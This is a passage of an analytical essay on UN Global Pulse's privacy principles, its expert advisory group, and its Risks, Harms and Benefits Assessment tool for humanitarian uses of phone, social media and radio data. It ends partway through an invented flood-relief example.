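# UN Global Pulse's privacy programme and its Risks, Harms and Benefits Assessment tool

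## Global Pulse, its data and its privacy principles, 2009 to 2016

UN Global Pulse is the innovation lab of the United Nations Secretary-General. It analyses data that companies and the public produce in daily life, such as phone records, social media posts and radio broadcasts, and looks for ways to use it in aid and development. In the mid-2010s it built a privacy programme around this work. The programme began with a set of written principles and also included an advisory group of outside experts and a questionnaire, the Risks, Harms and Benefits Assessment, that helps a team decide whether a data project should go ahead.

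### The lab and its data

Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon launched Global Pulse in late 2009, when governments were struggling to see how the economic crisis was affecting poor households. Household surveys can take months, but Global Pulse was founded on the guess that people's use of digital services changes as soon as their circumstances do. A family short of money, for instance, would buy less phone credit. Global Pulse's director, Robert Kirkpatrick, called digital services "sensor networks for human wellbeing" in *Big Data Innovation for Sustainable Development and Humanitarian Action*, a slide presentation from about 2016. The work was done in local offices called Pulse Labs, which opened in New York in 2010, Jakarta in 2012 and Kampala in 2013. According to UN Global Pulse's *2014 Annual Report* (2015), the labs began or finished 25 projects in 2014 and analysed more than 350 million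 tweets.

The phone projects relied on call detail records, in which a phone company logs the time and length of each call, the two numbers and the masts that carried it, but not what anyone said. The masts indicate roughly where each phone was. They stand 400 to 800 metres apart in crowded areas and two to three kilometres apart in the countryside, according to UN Global Pulse's primer *Mobile Phone Network Data for Development* (2013). Pulse Lab Kampala traced how people in Senegal move with the seasons to find work or graze livestock, using records that the operator Orange had released to researchers for a competition. In Mexico, Global Pulse and the operator Telefónica studied phone activity during the 2009 floods in Tabasco. A third project, with the World Food Programme, compared purchases of phone credit in an East African country with a household survey from the same period, and found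 that the purchases could be used as a proxy for what families spent on food at market.

Pulse Lab Jakarta estimated daily prices for beef, chicken, onions and chilli from Indonesians' tweets, and searched tweets about vaccines for rumours and religious worries. The Kampala lab followed public Facebook posts about contraception and teenage pregnancy. In 2014 it also began turning Ugandan community radio into searchable text, since radio reaches people who have neither a phone nor the internet. According to Kirkpatrick, Ugandan stations broadcast about 7.5 million words a day. The software picked out keywords in Ugandan English, Luganda and Acholi, and an analyst could then listen to the minutes around them. One clip in his slides is a complaint that government doctors steal medicine for their private clinics.

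Others had gathered nearly all of this data for their own purposes. Global Pulse encouraged "data philanthropy", its term for companies opening their data for public benefit. Orange customers in Senegal had signed up for phone service and were unlikely to have heard that their data could be used for migration research. The Ugandan project was an exception. It came closer to having people's agreement because, alongside Facebook posts, it used data from U-report, a UNICEF service whose users answer poll questions by text message.

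### Six concepts

Personal data are data about a person who is identified or could be, either directly or by linking the data with other information. The privacy notice for DISHA, a later Global Pulse project, lists names, addresses and email addresses as examples. A phone bill with the customer's name on it is also personal data.

De-identified phone records omit names and replace phone numbers with codes. An example in UN Global Pulse's primer shows a call of an hour and twelve minutes, made at 3:15 p.m. on a November day, from X76VG588RLPQ, near one mast, to A81UTC93KK52, near another.

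Re-identification means working out which person a code such as X76VG588RLPQ stands for. The primer cites a 2013 study by Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues, which used hourly locations, accurate to the nearest mast, for 1.5 million phone users. Four points in space and time were enough to single out 95% of them. To name the person behind a record, someone would still need to learn the four points from another source. A colleague might already know them, or a few dated photographs on a public profile could supply them.

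The mosaic effect is the re-identification of people by combining datasets that are harmless on their own. Suppose a phone identified only by a code is near a village's mast at night and a school's mast during school hours. If only one name appears in both the village's housing register and the school's public staff list, it probably belongs to the phone's owner.

Group harm is harm to a community that can be identified in data, even if every individual in it stays anonymous. Phone records from Côte d'Ivoire illustrate both this risk and the benefits of such data. In its primer, Global Pulse praised researchers who had used Orange's records to map poverty there and to suggest bus routes that would cut travel time in Abidjan by 10%. Critics of Orange's data project pointed out that call traffic can also expose ethnic, religious and political divisions. A militia, for example, might use records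 showing that people in two districts rarely call each other.

Proportionality is the rule that the risks and harms of using data must not be excessive in relation to the expected benefits. *Basic principles of data protection*, a chapter in a handbook for humanitarian organisations, defines it more strictly, as taking the least intrusive measures available. A dengue study in Pakistan illustrates this, though it was not a Global Pulse project. According to *The State of Mobile Data for Social Good Report* (2017), by UN Global Pulse and the mobile operators' trade body GSMA, the study used the records of almost 40 million Telenor subscribers. Only Telenor's own staff could see the detailed records, and the outside researchers received totals by area. The epidemic model needed only the flows of people between places, not the movements of individuals.

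### Whose law applies

Under the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations, the UN is immune from legal process in its member states unless it waives that immunity, and its documents are inviolable. A national data protection authority, which can act against a private company that mishandles phone records, therefore has no ready way to inspect a Pulse Lab's files or fine it. National law still binds the phone company that supplies the records, so in practice much of the legal control applied to that company when it handed them over, and the strength of that control depended on the country.

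Some agencies, such as the UN's refugee agency, wrote their own data protection policies. The UN system as a whole had only the UN General Assembly's *Guidelines for the Regulation of Computerized Personal Data Files* (1990), adopted as resolution 45/95. Most of the text is advice to states on what their laws should guarantee: fair and lawful collection, accuracy, a stated purpose, security, and a person's right to see and correct the information held about them. Under the one provision that mentions consent, nobody should use personal data for a purpose incompatible with the stated one unless the person concerned consents.

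A short second part extends the guidelines to international organisations, each of which should designate an authority to supervise compliance. A "humanitarian clause" lets an organisation specifically provide for departures from the rules when a file serves humanitarian assistance or the protection of the individual's human rights. Much of Global Pulse's disaster work might qualify, but a study of Indonesian chilli prices seems less likely to.

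The guidelines were out of date by the time Global Pulse needed them. In *Right to privacy*, the UN's special rapporteur on privacy, Ana Brian Nougrères (2024), proposed updating them because they predate the public internet, smartphones, social networks and big data. She also noted that they do not bind states. A more important weakness for Global Pulse is that they cover files on persons, and a table of coded phone records is arguably not such a file. The UN still had no common set of data privacy principles when UNDG (2017), its group of development agencies, issued guidance on big data that Global Pulse had drafted for it. UN-wide principles followed in 2018.

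### The first principles and an early critic

Meanwhile, Global Pulse wrote its own privacy principles. It had adopted a first set by late 2013 or 2014, when the London campaign group Privacy International published a critical article, *Big data*. The article is undated, but it describes a paper by Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz as recently published, and that paper first circulated in October 2013.

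Privacy International called the principles a step in the right direction but said that more needed to be done. It objected that combining datasets produces new information, often more intimate than anything a person agreed to share, and that no process exists for asking people whether they consent to this. It was not persuaded by the usual argument that anonymous data needs no consent, because one organisation may keep a dataset anonymous while another breaks the anonymity. It asked whether Global Pulse could guarantee that others along the chain would apply the same safeguards. It also raised the Côte d'Ivoire example, and it doubted that the data represented the people whom policy was meant to help, at a time when 31% of the developing world's population was online.

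Privacy International's arguments were about what could happen, and it did not report a case in which a Global Pulse project had exposed anyone. But the re-identification research it relied on was solid, and Global Pulse had cited the same study in its own primer. The question about other parties was also fair, because Global Pulse's whole method was to pass data between institutions. Privacy International's second piece, *Data for development*, named Global Pulse among the bodies that had praised data, and listed exclusion, discrimination and persecution among the risks.

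### The 2016 draft

The fullest statement of the principles from this period is a 2016 draft printed in UN Global Pulse's *Data Privacy & Data Protection Activities Overview*, a two-page leaflet. Global Pulse wrote there that the principles rest on no particular national or regional law and acknowledge the standards of the 1990 guidelines. (Elsewhere in the leaflet it dates those guidelines to 15 December 1989. That is the date of an earlier resolution, in which, as Joinet (1990), in *Revised version of the guidelines for the regulation of computerized personal data*, recorded, the General Assembly asked for a new draft.)

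At least one clause must have changed since the first version, because it tied Global Pulse's work to the Sustainable Development Goals, which UN member states adopted only in September 2015. Global Pulse had also set up its advisory group in 2014, partly to inform its privacy guidelines, and it thanked those who had commented on the text. It is unclear how many of the other clauses date from the first version, so none can safely be read as a direct reply to Privacy International, though several relate to what that organisation had said.

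Global Pulse uses data for research that fits the UN's mandate and furthers the Sustainable Development Goals. The 17 Goals range from economic opportunity to climate change, so this rules out little except commerce and policing. Global Pulse does not collect data directly from the people concerned, and uses only what its partners have lawfully collected, analysed or shared. This legal condition protects people much less in countries without strong privacy laws, a problem Privacy International had complained about.

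The central clause bars the use of data containing personal information "without the knowledge or proper consent of the data subject". Because of the "or", knowledge alone is enough on a literal reading. A phone company could meet the condition by texting its customers that the UN would be studying their records, even if no customer could refuse. The clause applies more widely than the 1990 guidelines, which require consent only for incompatible purposes, but it requires less. The draft also does not define personal information. Coded phone records might count, because four points can single a person out, in which case most of the phone projects needed at least a notice to subscribers. If they do not count, the clause hardly applied to the lab's main work.

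Only the phone company could ask the person recorded as X76VG588RLPQ for permission, because Global Pulse would first have had to find out who that was.

**Private communications.** The same test, knowledge or proper consent, applies to the content of private messages and calls. Call detail records contain no content, so this clause doesn't cover them. Another clause appears much stricter. Under it, Global Pulse will not "knowingly or purposefully" use data that someone shared with a reasonable expectation of privacy, and there is no exception for consent. The draft leaves open whether phone users have such an expectation about their movements, and a firm yes would have ended the phone projects.

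**Re-identification.** Global Pulse committed never to attempt "knowingly and purposely" to re-identify de-identified data without knowledge or proper consent, and to make all reasonable efforts to prevent "unlawful and unjustified" re-identification. Limiting the first commitment to deliberate attempts is sensible, because an analyst who recognises a neighbour's routine by accident has done nothing wrong. But the mosaic effect can re-identify people without anyone intending it, and only the second commitment addresses that. It also extends beyond Global Pulse's own conduct, which was Privacy International's point. Its wording also implies that some re-identification would be justified, without indicating who would decide.

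Under the minimum use principle, data should be adequate, relevant and not excessive "to the extent possible", judged against the purposes of the project or the purposes for which someone first obtained it. The second option is odd because a complete call log is not excessive for billing, so it would pass even if a project needed very little of it. A separate clause mostly fixes this by committing Global Pulse to proportionality and to the minimum necessary use, without that option.

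Before any "substantially new" project, Global Pulse assesses the risks and takes steps to reduce those it finds, weighing individual harms against positive impacts. The later questionnaire grew out of this commitment. Global Pulse deliberately chose to count benefits as well as harms. Kirkpatrick warned in his slides that misusing data may cause harm and that not using it may too. The primer gives the standard example. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, researchers used the positions of 1.9 million SIM cards to estimate where people had fled, and their estimates were more accurate than those of the country's civil protection agency.

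**Groups and vulnerable people.** Global Pulse considers how data use affects groups as well as individuals. This meets the Côte d'Ivoire objection in principle and goes further than the 1990 guidelines, whose only comparable rule is against compiling data likely to lead to discrimination, such as data on ethnic origin or political opinion. But a duty to consider these effects is a light one. Global Pulse also promised "even stricter standards of care" for vulnerable populations, persons at risk, children and sensitive data, but did not say what those standards were. The omission mattered because Global Pulse was building a tool with the UN refugee agency to find tweets in English, Greek, Arabic and Farsi along the routes that refugees were taking, and a record of where refugees are is valuable to people who want to harm them.

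**Security and partners.** The draft calls for reasonable technical and organisational safeguards against leaks, and for storing data no longer than necessary. Global Pulse checks its data and service providers before choosing them, and promises to ensure that they comply with the relevant law and with data protection standards. This is the closest the draft comes to addressing the question about others along the chain. Unlike most of the draft, the compliance clause has no softening adverb. It is perhaps the hardest promise to keep, because a lab with offices in three cities had limited ability to know what a phone company or a ministry did with a dataset afterwards.

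The draft does not address some of the criticism. It has no clause on whether data represents the poor, beyond a general call for adequate and relevant data. Privacy International had also endorsed Crawford and Schultz's proposal that people whom big data "adjudicates" should get notice, a hearing and an impartial adjudicator, but Global Pulse offered only "adequate openness" about its activities. It did not adopt the right in the 1990 guidelines to see and correct one's own data, though this right would be hard to exercise over coded records. The draft also does not designate a supervisory authority, which those guidelines call for in the case of every international organisation. The advisory group could make recommendations, but its members served in a personal capacity, and a phone user in Senegal or Uganda had no body outside Global Pulse to complain to.

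## The outside advisory group and the first trials of the tool, 2014 to 2016

The earliest known public mention of the advisory group is *UN Global Pulse Data Privacy Advisory Group* (2014), a notice dated 25 December from LIRNEasia, a research institute in Sri Lanka. It announced that the institute's chair, Rohan Samarajiva, was a member. Global Pulse's own reports give 2015 as the founding year, perhaps because the members first met in person that October. LIRNEasia's *Chair reappointed to UN Global Pulse Expert Group* (2019) repeats the 2014 date, which is the safer one to use.

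The notice also named Alex "Sandy" Pentland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Umar Saif, who chaired the IT board of Pakistan's Punjab province. The group also included Mauritius's data protection commissioner, Drudeisha Madhub, and Marcin de Kaminski of Sida, the Swedish development agency, which appears to have supported the Kampala lab. Privacy Laws & Business' *Academic speaker biographies* lists another member, Danilo Doneda, a Brazilian lawyer who advised his country's Ministry of Justice. Mila Romanoff, Global Pulse's legal and privacy specialist, coordinated the group.

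In its 2016 leaflet, UN Global Pulse described the group's members as experts from the public and private sectors, academia and civil society. It gave the group three aims: to help shape international discussion of data privacy, to raise awareness of the value of big data, and to find gaps in current practice and develop better practice. None of these aims involves approving, delaying or stopping a project, and no known document gives the group that power. Unlike a university ethics board, which can refuse a study, the advisers could only persuade. Their job was also partly promotional, since Global Pulse wanted them to speak up for the usefulness of big data as well as its responsible use.

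### The Hague, October 2015

The group met in The Hague on 23 and 24 October 2015. Global Pulse and Leiden University hosted the public part of the meeting, an expert conference on the 23rd, although Leiden University's *Big Data in development and humanitarian aid* lists admission as by invitation only. The speakers included managers from MasterCard and the phone company Orange, an official of the International Organization for Migration, and data protection commissioners from Berlin, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Mauritius. They were to discuss migration data in the refugee crisis, phone data in the fight against Ebola, and satellite images of earthquake damage. The advisers also met in closed session.

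At the meeting they tried out a draft of the assessment tool on three projects, which used mobile phone, radio and social media data. Global Pulse does not appear to have published the results or explained what it changed in the draft afterwards. The radio project was probably the Kampala lab's work on Ugandan community stations, but the phone and social media projects could each have been any of several.

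The results would have been useful because the three kinds of data pose different problems. A caller to a radio station has chosen to speak in public, but neighbours may recognise the voice. A phone subscriber is harder to recognise but has not chosen to share anything. If the same questions brought out both problems, that would be some evidence that one questionnaire can serve for all kinds of data. The main sign that the advisers influenced the tool is an acknowledgement in UN Global Pulse's *Risks, Harms and Benefits Assessment, Level 2* (2020), which thanks them among other contributors but does not describe what they contributed.

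In a post collected in LIRNEasia's *UN Global Pulse Archives*, Samarajiva called the two days "challenging" because they fell next to a conference of privacy commissioners and took place in Europe, where privacy had "quasi-religious status". He wrote that researchers like him were concerned first with traffic, badly planned cities and disease, and worked on privacy problems because these "get in the way of the larger purpose". A commissioner such as Madhub, by contrast, had a legal duty to start with privacy.

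### Consent

One dispute in the group was over whether consent given in an emergency is informed. A family that needs food and shelter will agree to almost anything an aid worker asks, and the aid worker has little time to explain what an analyst might later do with the data. But if an organisation stops asking for consent in emergencies, it no longer consults the people a leak could hurt most, some of whom may know of a danger the organisation has missed.

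With phone records, the difficulty with consent starts before the emergency, when a customer signs a contract. Three weeks after The Hague, several members discussed this at a workshop in João Pessoa, Brazil, transcribed in the Internet Governance Forum's *Big Data for Development* (2015). Madhub pointed out that customers cannot give informed consent to the most innovative uses of their data, because nobody has thought of those uses when a company first collects it. She argued that asking people to agree in advance to any future use makes consent meaningless. Letting them opt out may not help either, because their absence from a dataset that covers everyone else can itself reveal something about them.

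Madhub therefore wanted to rely less on consent and more on holding data users accountable. An organisation would assess the effect on privacy before each new use of personal data and follow the assessment's recommendations. In return, it could often reuse the data without asking the people concerned again. She thought it fair to put this burden on data users because they know best what they plan to do and get most of the benefit. Careless users would face legal liability and action by regulators.

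This is a good argument for a questionnaire like Global Pulse's, but the last step does not work for the UN because of its legal immunity. An audience member from a research institute in Rio de Janeiro raised this problem and suggested an international agreement or a UN regulation to cover organisations that national data protection laws do not.

The members also disagreed about whether the need for consent should depend on the likely harm. In slides for UN country teams, LIRNEasia (2015) had described an "evolution from a rights based approach to a harms based approach". Under a rights-based approach, subscribers have a claim over their records even if their use harms no one. Under a harms-based approach, the safeguards depend on how much harm a use could do, so a harmless use might need no consent.

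Samarajiva's research shows the appeal of the second approach. His team tracked people's movements by treating each phone's location at midnight as its owner's home and comparing it with the phone's location at other hours. He told the Internet Governance Forum workshop that this cost less than $30,000, including hardware, while a conventional transport survey cost $300,000 or $400,000 and took place only every three or four years. Asking every subscriber for permission would remove much of that advantage. He also counted being left out of the data as a harm, since planners may ignore people who are missing from it. Even in Myanmar, which had only just begun to get connected, there were about 50 SIM cards for every 100 people, so phone records covered the poor better than Facebook did.

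Doneda took a position between the two. He called consent "a bit" anachronistic for some uses of big data but expected it to keep a role. He described a draft Brazilian law that would also allow processing in the public interest or for a data controller's legitimate interests. He worried more about having no rules than about having strict ones. About a year earlier, a Brazilian phone company had announced that it would sell reports based on its customers' aggregated locations. Officials asked whether customers knew and had agreed, and the company put off the launch. Doneda argued that when the law is this unclear, responsible companies hold back while less scrupulous ones go ahead.

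The harms-based approach has a weakness, which is that the team that wants the data is usually the one estimating the harm. That team may also know little about local politics or the other datasets in circulation. But the rights-based approach, applied strictly, would have ruled out most of Global Pulse's phone projects. Global Pulse drew on both approaches. Romanoff told the workshop that personal information "cannot be used without consent", although the 2016 draft principles allowed its use with only the person's knowledge. She did not treat coded phone records as clearly personal, and for these she relied on assessing each case.

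### Re-identification and openness

A fixed threshold for re-identification would be convenient. The UN could, for example, bar projects from using a map on which any area contains fewer than 20 phones. Every team would know the rule, and none could relax it for a favourite project.

Global Pulse and MIT had studied how much detail projects need. They grouped call records by areas of different sizes, such as postcodes and municipalities, and compared the risk of re-identification with the usefulness of the data for tracking movement, for example after a disaster. Romanoff reported that smaller areas raise the risk but do not always make the data more useful. Sometimes totals for a whole municipality are enough. How much detail a project needs depends on its purpose, so a single threshold would be too loose for some projects and too strict for others.

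The risk also varies by country, and Samarajiva thought that Western experts exaggerated it for developing countries. Most phone users there have prepaid accounts, and he estimated that the registers linking accounts to people were less than 50% accurate. Operators in Sri Lanka had told him that about 70% of SIM cards were held by someone other than the registered owner. There were also fewer datasets to combine with phone records, since fewer than 5% of people used credit cards. He accepted that re-identification was "a real problem", but objected to assuming that what happened in an American case involving Netflix data would also happen in India.

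His figures give good reason to doubt that anyone could look up a whole population, but they are less reassuring about one person. A jealous husband or a local policeman who already knows where someone sleeps and works could find them in the data without a register of SIM cards, and the midnight method is designed to pick out homes. Derrick Cogburn, of American University, warned from the audience about the mosaic effect, and Romanoff agreed that records which count as anonymous in one country may become personal when someone links them to a dataset from another. A threshold that was safe in 2015 could therefore become unsafe even if the data stayed the same. The arguments on both sides favour judging each project separately, though this loses the protection that a fixed rule gives against a team's own enthusiasm.

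Natasha Jackson of GSMA and Samarajiva also disagreed about where call records should be kept. Jackson told the workshop that the records should never leave the operator's custody. Approved researchers could analyse them on the operator's premises and under its supervision, and only maps and statistics would go out. Samarajiva replied that this would stifle new research. He complained that operators use their computers mainly to find out why customers leave, and that researchers have to "beg and grovel" for spare time on them when they could do the same work on $20,000 of their own hardware. GSMA's rule is nevertheless much safer, because it leaves no copy outside the operator that could leak.

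The group also debated how much openness is safe. If Global Pulse publishes what data it holds and how it analyses them, outsiders can find mistakes and the people concerned can object. But a detailed description of a refugee project could help someone find the refugees, and a phone company may refuse to take part if competitors can learn about its network. Madhub thought one advantage of privacy assessments was that data users could carry them out without revealing confidential plans. Romanoff said that transparency was "not enough" without security and respect for privacy rights, and presented the advisory group itself as a means of transparency. The group provided only limited transparency, since the public could not see what the advisers saw. Publishing a summary of each assessment, without locations or commercial details, would have met most of the security concerns.

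### The risk of not using data

The advisory group also discussed how data non-use, or deciding not to use available data, can cause harm. It drew on the examples of Typhoon Haiyan in 2013 and the Ebola outbreak of 2014.

Haiyan killed more than 6,000 people in the Philippines. As after the Haiti earthquake, location data could have helped relief agencies find people who had fled. But the storm cut phone service in some of the places it hit hardest, so phone records would have been sparsest where people most needed help.

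Ebola was the more disputed case. Africa had 89 mobile phones for every 100 inhabitants, according to Brookings' *How to use big data to combat Ebola*, and call records could help show how the disease was spreading. If many people travel from an infected district to a particular town, for example, health workers can prepare a clinic there. Jackson explained that operators were nervous about sharing such records because the law in the affected countries did not clearly allow it and they could be penalised for breaching confidentiality. There were also too few local analysts to do the work on the operators' premises. To the extent that the data went unused, it was more because of legal fears than because anyone had judged that the risks outweighed the benefits.

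The argument against non-use rests on the assumption that the records would have helped, which *Ebola* (McDonald, 2016) challenged. Sean McDonald, who worked at the messaging organisation FrontlineSMS, accused humanitarian organisations of underestimating the practical and legal consequences of bringing digital systems into disasters. He told a mailing list that modelling with call records was experimental and probably violated West African data laws, which he considered well developed but poorly enforced. In a passage from the paper quoted by Responsible Data, a network of practitioners, he objected to using the "social license created by disaster" to experiment on the people affected on the assumption that things could not get worse. According to the summary of a later talk, *Sean McDonald on Ebola and the Law of Disaster Experimentation*, there is no real way to judge how accurate such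 predictive models are.

Another reason to doubt the benefit is that Ebola spreads through direct contact with a sick person's body fluids, and call records can show travel between districts but not who touched whom. The records might have been useful for deciding where to put clinics, but much less useful for contact tracing, one of the uses without consent that the preface to McDonald's paper discusses.

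McDonald's objection does not prove that the records were useless. Supporters could answer that the benefit was unproven partly because operators had been reluctant to share them, and that no method could pass such a test if nobody could try it. But researchers could have tried it on records from past epidemics, without waiting for an emergency in which people had no chance to refuse. The assessment tool should therefore count non-use as a risk only if the team also has to show evidence that the data would help, because otherwise a severe enough disaster could justify almost any project.

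### The 2016 checklist

Global Pulse published its first checklist, the Data Innovation Risk Assessment Tool, in 2016. The *Responsible Data Guidelines* of CGIAR, a network of agricultural research centres, explain that the tool should be used before a new project starts, when an existing project takes on a new data source or technology, and when a project changes substantially. Reassessment matters because a team might otherwise get approval for a harmless study and then add a second dataset that exposes people. The assessment should cover how the data is collected, transmitted, analysed and stored, and how the results are published.

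The checklist appeared in *A guide to data innovation for development*, which Global Pulse wrote with the UN Development Programme (UNDP), with support from UN Volunteers. According to its release text, the guide takes staff of UN agencies and international charities from a first idea to a proof of concept. Its three parts cover exploring the problem, assembling a team and writing a work plan, and each consists of practical tools. A team would therefore come across the privacy questions while it was still designing the project and choosing partners, when it is easiest to change the data source or drop the idea.

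The guide drew on projects by UNDP offices in Armenia, Egypt, Kosovo, Macedonia, Sudan and Tunisia. In the Tunisian project, the national statistics institute learned to track how people on social media felt about corruption. A government could use this kind of tracking to learn that the public is losing patience with bribery, but also to identify who is complaining. A team would therefore need to decide before it started whether officials would receive percentages or the posts themselves.

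Staff from more than 17 UN agencies tested the guide's tools at a two-day workshop in September 2016, a much wider trial than the one in The Hague. UNDP and Global Pulse described the workshop's purpose as making sure that the tools were applicable. It was too short to determine whether the checklist's answers matched the harm that projects later caused.

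## How the assessment tool works: the 2019 checklist and the 2020 full assessment

Global Pulse revised its 2016 checklist in 2019, and the revised version is Level 1 of the assessment tool. In 2020 it published Level 2, a fuller assessment for riskier projects.

### Level 1: the checklist

Level 1 of UN Global Pulse's *Risks, Harms and Benefits Assessment Tool* fills 14 pages. It has 19 questions in five parts, followed by a sixth part for the decision. The project leader should answer the questions with a mixed group of experts and, "where reasonably practical", someone who represents the people the data could affect. The possible answers to all but one question are Yes, No, Don't know and Not applicable. Each question has guidance notes, often much longer than the question itself.

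In Part 1, which covers the type of data, the team answers whether the data directly identifies people, whether someone could single out a person in it using readily available means, and whether any of it is sensitive. For the second question, the team should consider how much money, time, skill and technology it would take to single someone out. Coded phone records should get a Yes here. Sensitive data includes the usual categories, such as health, religion and political opinions, but also financial data and anything about children or people at risk of harm. Almost everyone in a refugee camp or a flood zone could be at risk, so most humanitarian projects would have at least one Yes. A Yes does not stop a project, but the team should treat the risk of harm as higher when it answers the later questions.

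**Part 2** covers access and use. The team first records whether it got the data directly from people or through a provider such as a phone company. It then assesses whether it has a legitimate basis for using the data, whether the provider has one for sharing it, and whether the use complies with the law and the terms attached to the data. For example, a telecoms regulator may have to give permission. The provider can rely on consent that customers gave indirectly through online terms of use, which is a weak standard because few customers read them.

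The other questions in this part cover whether the team's purpose is as narrow as practical and compatible with the purpose for which it obtained the data. The team also checks that it has no more data than it needs, will not keep it longer than necessary, has looked for errors and bias, and has reasonable security. According to one note, whoever removes the names from a dataset should not also analyse it, because that person may remember who is who.

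**Part 3** covers communication and has two questions. The first is whether the team has told, or will tell, the people concerned, the public or other appropriate parties how it is using the data. The second is whether publishing the data or the results carries risks that are high compared with the benefits. The notes include a warning about the mosaic effect. A team that wants to release a dataset openly must assess that release separately.

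**Part 4** covers transfers. Its only question is whether partners, including research institutes and cloud companies, meet standards at least as strict as the checklist's. Teams should find out where a cloud company keeps its servers, since the location can affect which laws apply and whether a UN agency's immunities protect the data.

In Part 5, on risks and harms, the team says whether its use of data poses risks to individuals or groups, whether it can reduce those risks, and whether the project is likely to cause harm. Global Pulse distinguishes risks from harms. For example, a leaked file is a risk, and the arrest of someone who appears in it is a harm. Analysis usually produces a new dataset. Global Pulse counts this as a risk too, and the team must assess it before using or disclosing the new data.

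**Part 6: decision.** The answers that signal a risk are as follows.

| Questions | Subject | Answer that signals a risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 to 1.3 | Identifying or sensitive data | Yes |
| 2.1 | Where the data came from | None listed |
| 2.2 to 2.7 | Legitimacy, purpose, amount, storage time, accuracy, security | No |
| 3.1 | Telling people about the project | None listed |
| 3.2 | Risks of publication | Yes |
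| 4.1 | Partners' standards | No |
| 5.1 | Risks to people | Yes |
| 5.2 | Ability to reduce the risks | No |
| 5.3 | Likely harm | Yes |

A "Don't know" answer to any question counts as a risk factor. The team has to consult an expert, then return to the form and change the answer, and it should not make a final decision while any "Don't know" remains. Otherwise, a team could treat its own ignorance as a sign that a project is safe. The team also has to explain every "Not applicable" answer in writing, so it can't use that option to avoid a difficult question.

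The form ends with four possible outcomes. The team can cancel the project because the risks and harms outweigh the benefits and it cannot reduce them. It can go ahead after reducing risks that would otherwise outweigh the benefits. It can go ahead because harm is unlikely, would not be severe and is outweighed by the benefits. It can also record that it does not know and needs expert advice. None of these outcomes fits a project with a serious risk and an even larger benefit, which describes much of disaster relief. Such a project needs Level 2, which the form does not list as an outcome.

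### Using data without consent

According to the checklist, a team should get informed consent before it collects data, and again before it reuses the data for a purpose that the first consent did not cover. Even with consent, the team should weigh the harms against the benefits, because people often agree without enough information.

An exception applies when asking is impossible or not reasonably practical, such as in an emergency when the team has lost contact with the people concerned. Experts may then consider, "as a last resort", using the data in the best or vital interest of a person or group. Global Pulse's examples are saving lives and reuniting families. The team must carry out an additional, detailed assessment and conclude that the use is fair and legitimate. However, "best interest" is much broader than "vital interest" and could cover uses that few people would call a last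 resort, such as planning a new bus route for a district.

Global Pulse's 2016 draft principles require the person's knowledge or consent, with no exception for emergencies. If Global Pulse could not reach flood survivors, the principles would bar it from using their personal information, while the checklist might allow it. In ordinary circumstances the checklist is stricter, because it calls for informed consent when notifying the person would be enough under the principles.

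A team might also never reach the last-resort test, because UN Global Pulse lists an international organisation's mandate as an example of a legitimate basis for using personal data, alongside consent, legal authority and vital interests. A UN agency with a mandate for disaster relief could therefore answer Yes to the question about legitimacy without considering whether it could have asked people for consent. Global Pulse does not explain how this list fits with the last-resort test. The test protects people better because it requires an agency to justify not asking in the particular case, rather than rely on a mandate that covers everything it does.

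### Level 2: the full assessment

Global Pulse is inconsistent about when a project needs Level 2. According to the Level 2 form, a team should complete it when the checklist identifies "medium or high" risks or harms. Global Pulse mentions only high risks on the tool's web page, *Risks, Harms and Benefits Assessment Tool* (2016), and high or unclear risks in the checklist. A medium risk therefore leads to Level 2 only under the form's wording. The checklist also has no scale that separates medium from high, so the choice is largely up to the team.

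UN Global Pulse recommends that at least four people with different backgrounds complete and review Level 2, such as a project manager, a data scientist, a privacy or legal specialist and a security specialist. If the project involves children, disabled people or another vulnerable group, the team should consider adding someone who has worked with that group. It should also consider adding someone from outside the institution "where reasonably possible and beneficial". The team keeps a record of who attended, what they disagreed about and how they resolved it, at least until the project is over and the data deleted. The record is for authorised staff and auditors, and the form does not require the team to publish the record or a summary of it.

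The team first assesses the benefits. It describes the problem, names any Sustainable Development Goal the project would advance, and estimates the likelihood, magnitude and significance of the benefits. Likelihood is the percentage chance that the project achieves its aim. Magnitude is the number of people it could affect. Significance is a score from 1 to 7 that should reflect how much the project itself contributes and how soon. A system that directs relief trucks next week would normally score higher than a study that might improve relief work one day.

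The team then estimates the likelihood, again in per cent, of eight common risks:

- an accidental leak of the raw data or the findings
- deliberate disclosure by a member of the project
- destruction of the data, for example because there is no backup
- misuse for a purpose the organisation did not authorise, including by people who properly obtained the published results
- re-identification
- a breach of the law or of a contract
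- inaccurate, outdated or irrelevant data
- the creation of a new dataset that is itself sensitive

The team can add other risks. It then labels each risk high or low, and should choose high until it has some basis for measuring the risk or a way to reduce it. For each high risk, it plans countermeasures, such as deleting unneeded data or making the data less detailed, and explains whether these reduce the risk to low. If all the risks are low, it moves on to the harms. There is no instruction for a risk that stays high, but the guidance on the final decision allows for high risks, because the harm they could cause may be too mild to outweigh the benefits.

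The tool lists five categories of harm and leaves space for others: physical, infringement of rights, economic, psychological and emotional, and social. The team considers each category separately for people the data identifies and for people it doesn't. Global Pulse explains why with an example that appears at both levels. A project unrelated to an election accidentally detects a group of people who protested against government policies. It shows which village they came from, but not who they are. The authorities could then restrict free speech in the whole village, including for people who never protested.

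For each harm, the team estimates the number of people or homes affected (or the size of a financial loss), the severity on a scale of 1 to 7 and the likelihood as a percentage. It also names the Sustainable Development Goal that the harm could set back. Severity means how serious the harm is for the person or group affected, and Global Pulse notes that cultures differ in how much they value privacy. A team of outsiders might use this reasonable point to give a low score to a loss of privacy that local people would mind a great deal, so the safest way to judge severity is to ask some of them.

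For the final comparison, the team may fill in a chart with columns for the benefits of using the data, the risks of using it and the risks of not using it. The rows are likelihood, magnitude and severity or significance. Each member then writes down whether the project should go ahead, gives reasons and signs.

### An invented example

Suppose a flood has driven people from their homes, and a relief agency wants phone records to find out where they went. The project has a 60% chance of helping 200,000 people. It also has a 3% chance of exposing 5,000 villagers, because the records would show that they fled to a rebel-held town, and the army might treat them as rebel supporters. Multiplying each chance by the number of people gives an expected 120,000 people helped and 150 harmed, or 800 helped for each person harmed.

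The form includes neither this multiplication nor a threshold for an acceptable result. But a team that has percentages and head counts may well multiply them, and the result is misleading in several ways.

The villagers could bear all of the danger and get none of the food or medicine. The figure of 150 is also a very unlikely outcome, because if exposure endangers everyone in the village, either nobody comes to harm or all 5,000 do.

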